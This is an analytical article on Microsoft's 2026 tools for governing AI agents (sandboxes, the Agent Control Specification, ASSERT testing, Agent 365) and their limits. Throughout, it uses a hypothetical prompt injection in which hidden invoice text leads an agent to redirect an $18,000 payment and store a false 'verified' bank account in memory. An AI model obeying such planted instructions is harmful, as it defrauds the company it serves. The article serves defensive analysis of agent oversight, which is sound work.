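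In at least one part of Foundry, Microsoft still has a person decide whether to change an agent. Agent Optimizer, a tool in preview, proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). Brady writes that it "never changes a production agent automatically".

Parikh doesn't expect every company to apply equally strict checks. He told Analyse Asia that GitHub's controls let companies choose their place on a "slider of risk". Large companies could connect the controls to their compliance and audit programs, while a startup without such programs could move fast and would "hopefully have those problems" once it had grown. That makes sense for paperwork that only large companies need, but it is poor guidance for a five-person startup whose agent handles medical records, because the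 damage from a leak depends on the data, not the number of employees.

Parikh's main example of what delegation can achieve is Singapore Airlines, which he described to both Runtime and Analyse Asia. The airline had planned 11 weeks to rework part of its consumer app and finished in five using GitHub Copilot. The team later cleared its backlog of features and bugs. Parikh acknowledged that such a large saving was "not very common". He suggested to Runtime that clearing backlogs this way could also make applications more secure, which is plausible if the backlog contains security fixes.

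However, the case is about speed, not security. It also compares a finished project with an estimate, and software estimates are often wrong. Neither interview says how many vulnerabilities the new code had or how many faults users found after its release. Runtime disclosed below its interview that Microsoft paid for its travel and accommodation at Ignite. That is no reason to doubt the quotations, but the published interview contains no follow-up question about the security of the airline's app.

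## Controls on running agents: the platform of 2026

Parikh returned to speed and control in June 2026, in a post for the Build conference titled *AI alone won't change your business. The system running it will*. Microsoft's index of blog posts lists it under Parikh's name and title, so it counts as his statement, though a communications team may well have helped with the wording. He wrote that success with agents depends on the system around the model, which should be a single integrated system, "secured and governed by design", that keeps improving. "Governance is easy to claim and much harder to deliver," he wrote. He proposed to deliver it by extending the products companies already use for identity, data rules and threat detection to cover agents.

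In a separate post for Build, Microsoft (2026) said that developers ship systems that "demand governance, security and trust from day one", but nothing confirms that Parikh wrote the post. Parikh used the phrase "from day one" more narrowly, about the controls GitHub provides while developers build, test and release an agent. The Microsoft post also presents the platform as a way to reduce trade-offs between "security and speed". Parikh came closest to this when he warned that disconnected tools "can slow teams down and introduce unnecessary risk".

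A single platform can plausibly reduce the trade-off between security and quick set-up. A developer who has to connect a separate identity service, log store and policy tool will be tempted to leave one out, and that temptation mostly disappears if the agent gets all three when it is deployed. A platform helps much less with decisions that need human judgment, such as whether to pay a strange invoice.

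### Sandboxes

An agent that opens files or runs code can do damage before anyone reviews its work. A sandbox limits the damage by restricting what the agent's software can reach. Microsoft Execution Containers provide sandboxes on Windows. A developer or administrator specifies what an agent may use, and the operating system enforces those limits. If a prompt injection leads an agent to request a payroll folder it isn't allowed to use, the operating system refuses. Microsoft says that OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, already runs inside these containers.

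In the cloud, Foundry's hosted agents get a new sandbox for every session, with its own computing power, memory and file system. The sessions are kept apart by a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, according to Sutheesh (2026) in *Microsoft Build 2026 Recap*. A sandbox starts in under a tenth of a second and costs nothing while idle. This supports Parikh's argument, because developers have little reason to skip isolation that is so quick and cheap.

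If malicious code in a supplier's file took over the software that agent 17 uses to read invoices, the sandbox should keep that code away from the manufacturer's other 39 agents. The sandbox would not stop the false invoice, because agent 17 is supposed to open invoice files and use its tool for proposing payments.

Memory that outlasts a session creates another gap. Tina Schuchman, who leads Foundry within CoreAI, describes in a post for Microsoft (2026) a developer who tells a code-review agent once to check test coverage first, then new dependencies, then breaking changes. Weeks later the agent still follows that order. An attacker's instruction might persist the same way, since closing the sandbox wouldn't remove it from the agent's memory. If agent 17 remembered that the finance department had approved the supplier's new bank account, it might direct payments for later, genuine invoices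 to the criminal too.

### Rules at five points

The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft presented at Build, is an open standard for where checks belong in an agent's work. It defines five points: input, model, state (the agent's record of the task so far), tool execution and output. A company writes its rules in a text file that it can audit and reuse when it changes the framework its agents are built on. The checks are deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same result, which isn't true of a language model. The manufacturer might write these rules:

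1. **Input:** reject an invoice if the file contains text that a person looking at the page couldn't see.
2. **Model:** remove other suppliers' prices from anything sent to the model.
3. **State:** don't let the agent record a bank account as verified unless someone in finance has confirmed it.
4. **Tool execution:** refuse to propose a payment if the account number differs from the one in the supplier file.
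5. **Output:** block any message to a supplier that contains another supplier's bank details.

The fourth rule would stop the $18,000 payment even if the hidden text had fooled the model, because the rule compares two account numbers and ignores the agent's reasons. It would also reduce checking. If 1 percent of the 2,000 daily payments involved a changed account, the rule would send 20 to a person. At ten minutes per phone call, those would take about three hours and 20 minutes a day, compared with 67 hours to check every payment.

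But the rules catch only problems their authors anticipated. If a dishonest supplier billed for goods that never arrived and asked for payment to the usual account, the invoice would pass all five checks. The specification standardizes where the checks go but not how good they are, so a company could adopt it and still write useless rules. A developer might also connect an agent to the payment system by a route that skips the tool check. Foundry's Toolboxes, in preview in June, make this less likely by giving an agent one managed connection to all its tools.

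Many developers won't know which rules they need. Brady describes a questionnaire in Foundry that covers an agent's audience, data and purpose and then recommends controls, such as filters for personal information, with "no security expertise required". This should be better than having no controls, but the recommendations depend on the developer's answers. If a developer forgets that an agent can open old email attachments, the recommendations won't account for that access.

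### From written policy to tests

Most companies already have written policies, but they wrote them for people. Microsoft's ASSERT, short for Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing, is an open-source tool that tests whether an agent follows a policy. It puts the policy in measurable terms, generates situations in which the agent might break it, and reports the failures. If a policy requires staff to verify changes of bank details, the tests might include an invoice with a new account number, an invoice with a note claiming that finance had approved the change, and an email that appears to come from the finance director.

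Schuchman described ASSERT and the specification as two stages of one process. If the email from the false director fools agent 17 in a test, a developer can add a rule to block the same mistake in live use before a criminal exploits it.

The tests depend heavily on the wording of the policy. "Verify" could mean phoning a number already on file or replying to the email that announced the change. If the generated tests accept an email reply, an agent could pass by asking the criminal who sent the email to confirm the account. Policies also leave out rules any employee would know, such as not paying the same invoice twice, and a tool that works from the text may never test for them. Someone from the finance department should read the generated situations before anyone trusts the score.

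Parikh's third principle, continuous improvement, requires repeated testing. In his Build post he described agents that improve from the record of their own work, and wrote that this loop is "governed, not closed" because companies can audit it and control how changes roll out. He wants developers to keep evals in GitHub next to the agent's code, with version numbers for both, so a company can look up which tests the current version passed. He promised a system that becomes more autonomous "but never beyond your reach", which will hold only while people have time to read the proposed changes.

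### Agent 365 and the agents nobody listed

Sandboxes, rules and tests only help with agents that someone has set up to use them. Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025 partly to deal with the rest. In *From idea to deployment* (2025), the company called ungoverned agents "the new shadow IT". Shadow IT is software that employees use without telling the IT department.

Parikh wrote that Agent 365 lets administrators see who deployed each agent, what data and tools it can access, how it behaves and what it costs, and lets them enforce policies on it. The manufacturer could look up every agent connected to its invoice system and perhaps find a 41st that a purchasing clerk had set up without telling anyone.

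CRN's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026) reports that, at Build, Microsoft extended Agent 365 to agents that run on employees' own machines. According to Sutheesh, the preview started with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, with OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex due about two weeks later.

Parikh overstated the catalog's coverage when he wrote that "every agent in your organization shows up in a single catalog". The search for local agents covers devices that the company manages, so it would presumably miss an agent on an employee's private laptop, and it may miss one that an employee wrote in an afternoon. Even a complete catalog wouldn't show which agent was about to make a mistake.

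Agents are also becoming more like colleagues. Foundry's "autopilot" agents, in preview since June, have their own Entra identity, email address and place in the organization chart, and can start conversations. Microsoft says Agent 365 makes everything they do attributable and auditable. But if outsiders can email an agent, they can send it hidden instructions directly.

Microsoft also meters much of the agents' work at one cent per "Copilot Credit", which provides a crude extra control. Administrators can choose which agents may spend credits and cap each person's use. An agent stuck in a loop that used 5,000 credits an hour would cost $3,000 over a 60-hour weekend, while a cap of 10,000 credits would limit the loss to $100, whatever caused the loop. The cap does not protect against the false invoice, because processing it uses about as many credits as processing a real one.

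| Control | What it mainly limits | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| Execution Containers | What an agent can reach on a Windows machine | Preview, June 2026 (Sutheesh calls it an alpha) |
| Hosted agents | Damage spreading between cloud sessions | Preview, June 2026; general release planned by early July |
| Agent Control Specification | Actions that break a written rule | Open source; preview, June 2026 |
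| ASSERT | Release of agents that break policy in tests | Open source, June 2026 |
| Guardrail questionnaire | Missing basic controls | Preview, June 2026 |
| Agent 365 | Unknown and unmanaged agents | Generally available since May 2026 |
| Agent 365 for local agents | Unknown agents on employees' machines | Preview, June 2026 |

The evidence that these controls work is thin. Microsoft's Build posts give no figures for how often attackers escaped a sandbox, how often a rule blocked legitimate work, or how often ASSERT missed a fault. The posts include praise from customers, but an executive at KPMG describes only what hosted agents "will provide", and KPMG is also one of Microsoft's launch partners for the control specification. Stronger evidence would come from outside researchers attacking the same agent with and without the controls and publishing both success rates.

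### Autumn 2026

Parikh also wrote *Evolving every layer of the stack*, the post for GitHub Universe, GitHub's developer conference, in October 2026. Its one-sentence summary presents GitHub as "the most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". It doesn't mention security or governance, though one sentence is limited evidence of what the post covers.

On October 19, Microsoft published "Securing the agentic insider" by Hayete Gallot, the executive vice president for security. The title compares agents to insiders, as Abdo's post did. Parikh did not use the word "insider" in June, although he acknowledged that some agents "have access they shouldn't". His phrase "governed by design" emphasizes what developers build in beforehand, while "insider" puts more emphasis on watching what agents do afterwards.

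InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended identity, governance and cost controls for agents across Azure, Foundry, Entra and Defender. Satya Nadella and Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, gave the opening keynote at Ignite in November, according to Yeung's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* (2026). No remarks by Parikh at the event have surfaced, but he may have spoken at one of its many smaller sessions.

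Nadella said that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A manufacturer that did this could replace the model behind agent 17 without changing who decides what the agent may do.

### Overlapping products and a single supplier

By the end of 2025, Microsoft had at least three tools for overseeing agents. Foundry Control Plane was for developers and Agent 365 was for IT administrators. According to Futurum's *GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe*, GitHub also released a preview of an Enterprise Agent Control Plane at its October 2025 conference, alongside Agent HQ, a workspace where developers assign tasks to several agents and track their progress. These tools overlap. For example, a GitHub coding agent on an employee's laptop might come under both GitHub's controls and Agent 365, and staff need to know which setting applies if one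 allows an action that the other blocks.

Parikh's Build post offers a partial answer by giving each product a role. Developers build agents in GitHub and run them in Foundry, while administrators govern them with Agent 365. Forrester's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) found the conference's message "more opinionated, prescriptive, and decidedly full-stack" than before, which suggests that Microsoft had become clearer about how the products fit together. Some confusion remained. Sutheesh cited Parikh's post and said he was describing the same six-step lifecycle, but he had developers build agents in Foundry instead of GitHub and added billing as a step. If Sutheesh, who wrote a long guide to the conference, can mix up the products, busy administrators probably will too.

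Dependence on one supplier is a more serious problem, and better labels won't fix it. Hinchcliffe (2026) observes in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* that Microsoft wants to give agents more work and also supply much of the machinery that constrains them. A company that buys both relies on Microsoft's records to check whether Microsoft's agents behaved properly. If a fault in Entra gave an agent the wrong access, the same fault might make the sign-in log look normal. Nadella's principle applies here as well. Microsoft now sells its own models, so a customer could buy both the intelligence and the tools for exercising authority over it from one company, though the customer still sets the policies.

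Microsoft sells many of these products together, which makes it easy for customers to become dependent on it. Its Microsoft 365 E7 subscription combines Agent 365 with Copilot, the Entra suite and many of Microsoft's advanced security features, according to *Secure agentic AI end to end* (2026). A company that has paid for the whole package has less reason to pay another vendor for an independent check.

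Microsoft replies that the platform is open. ASSERT and the control specification are open source and work with other companies' frameworks, Foundry runs agents built with rival tools, and Agent 365 covers agents "regardless of where they're hosted". This is a good answer for rules and tests, which a company could take to another supplier, but a weaker one for the rest. Hinchcliffe distinguishes a connector, which lets another agent reach a service, from real portability, which means moving policy decisions, evaluations and records of past actions to another system and continuing to operate. He considers a working exit test stronger evidence than support for open connections.

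Accepting some dependence on one supplier can also be reasonable. Tools from five suppliers can leave gaps between them, as Parikh warned, and a small company may lack the staff to find those gaps. It could use one main supplier and add independent safeguards. The manufacturer, for example, could run its agents on Microsoft's platform, send a copy of their logs to a store that Microsoft doesn't operate, and have its bank refuse any payment to a new account until a named employee approves it. The bank's check would still work if every Microsoft control failed.
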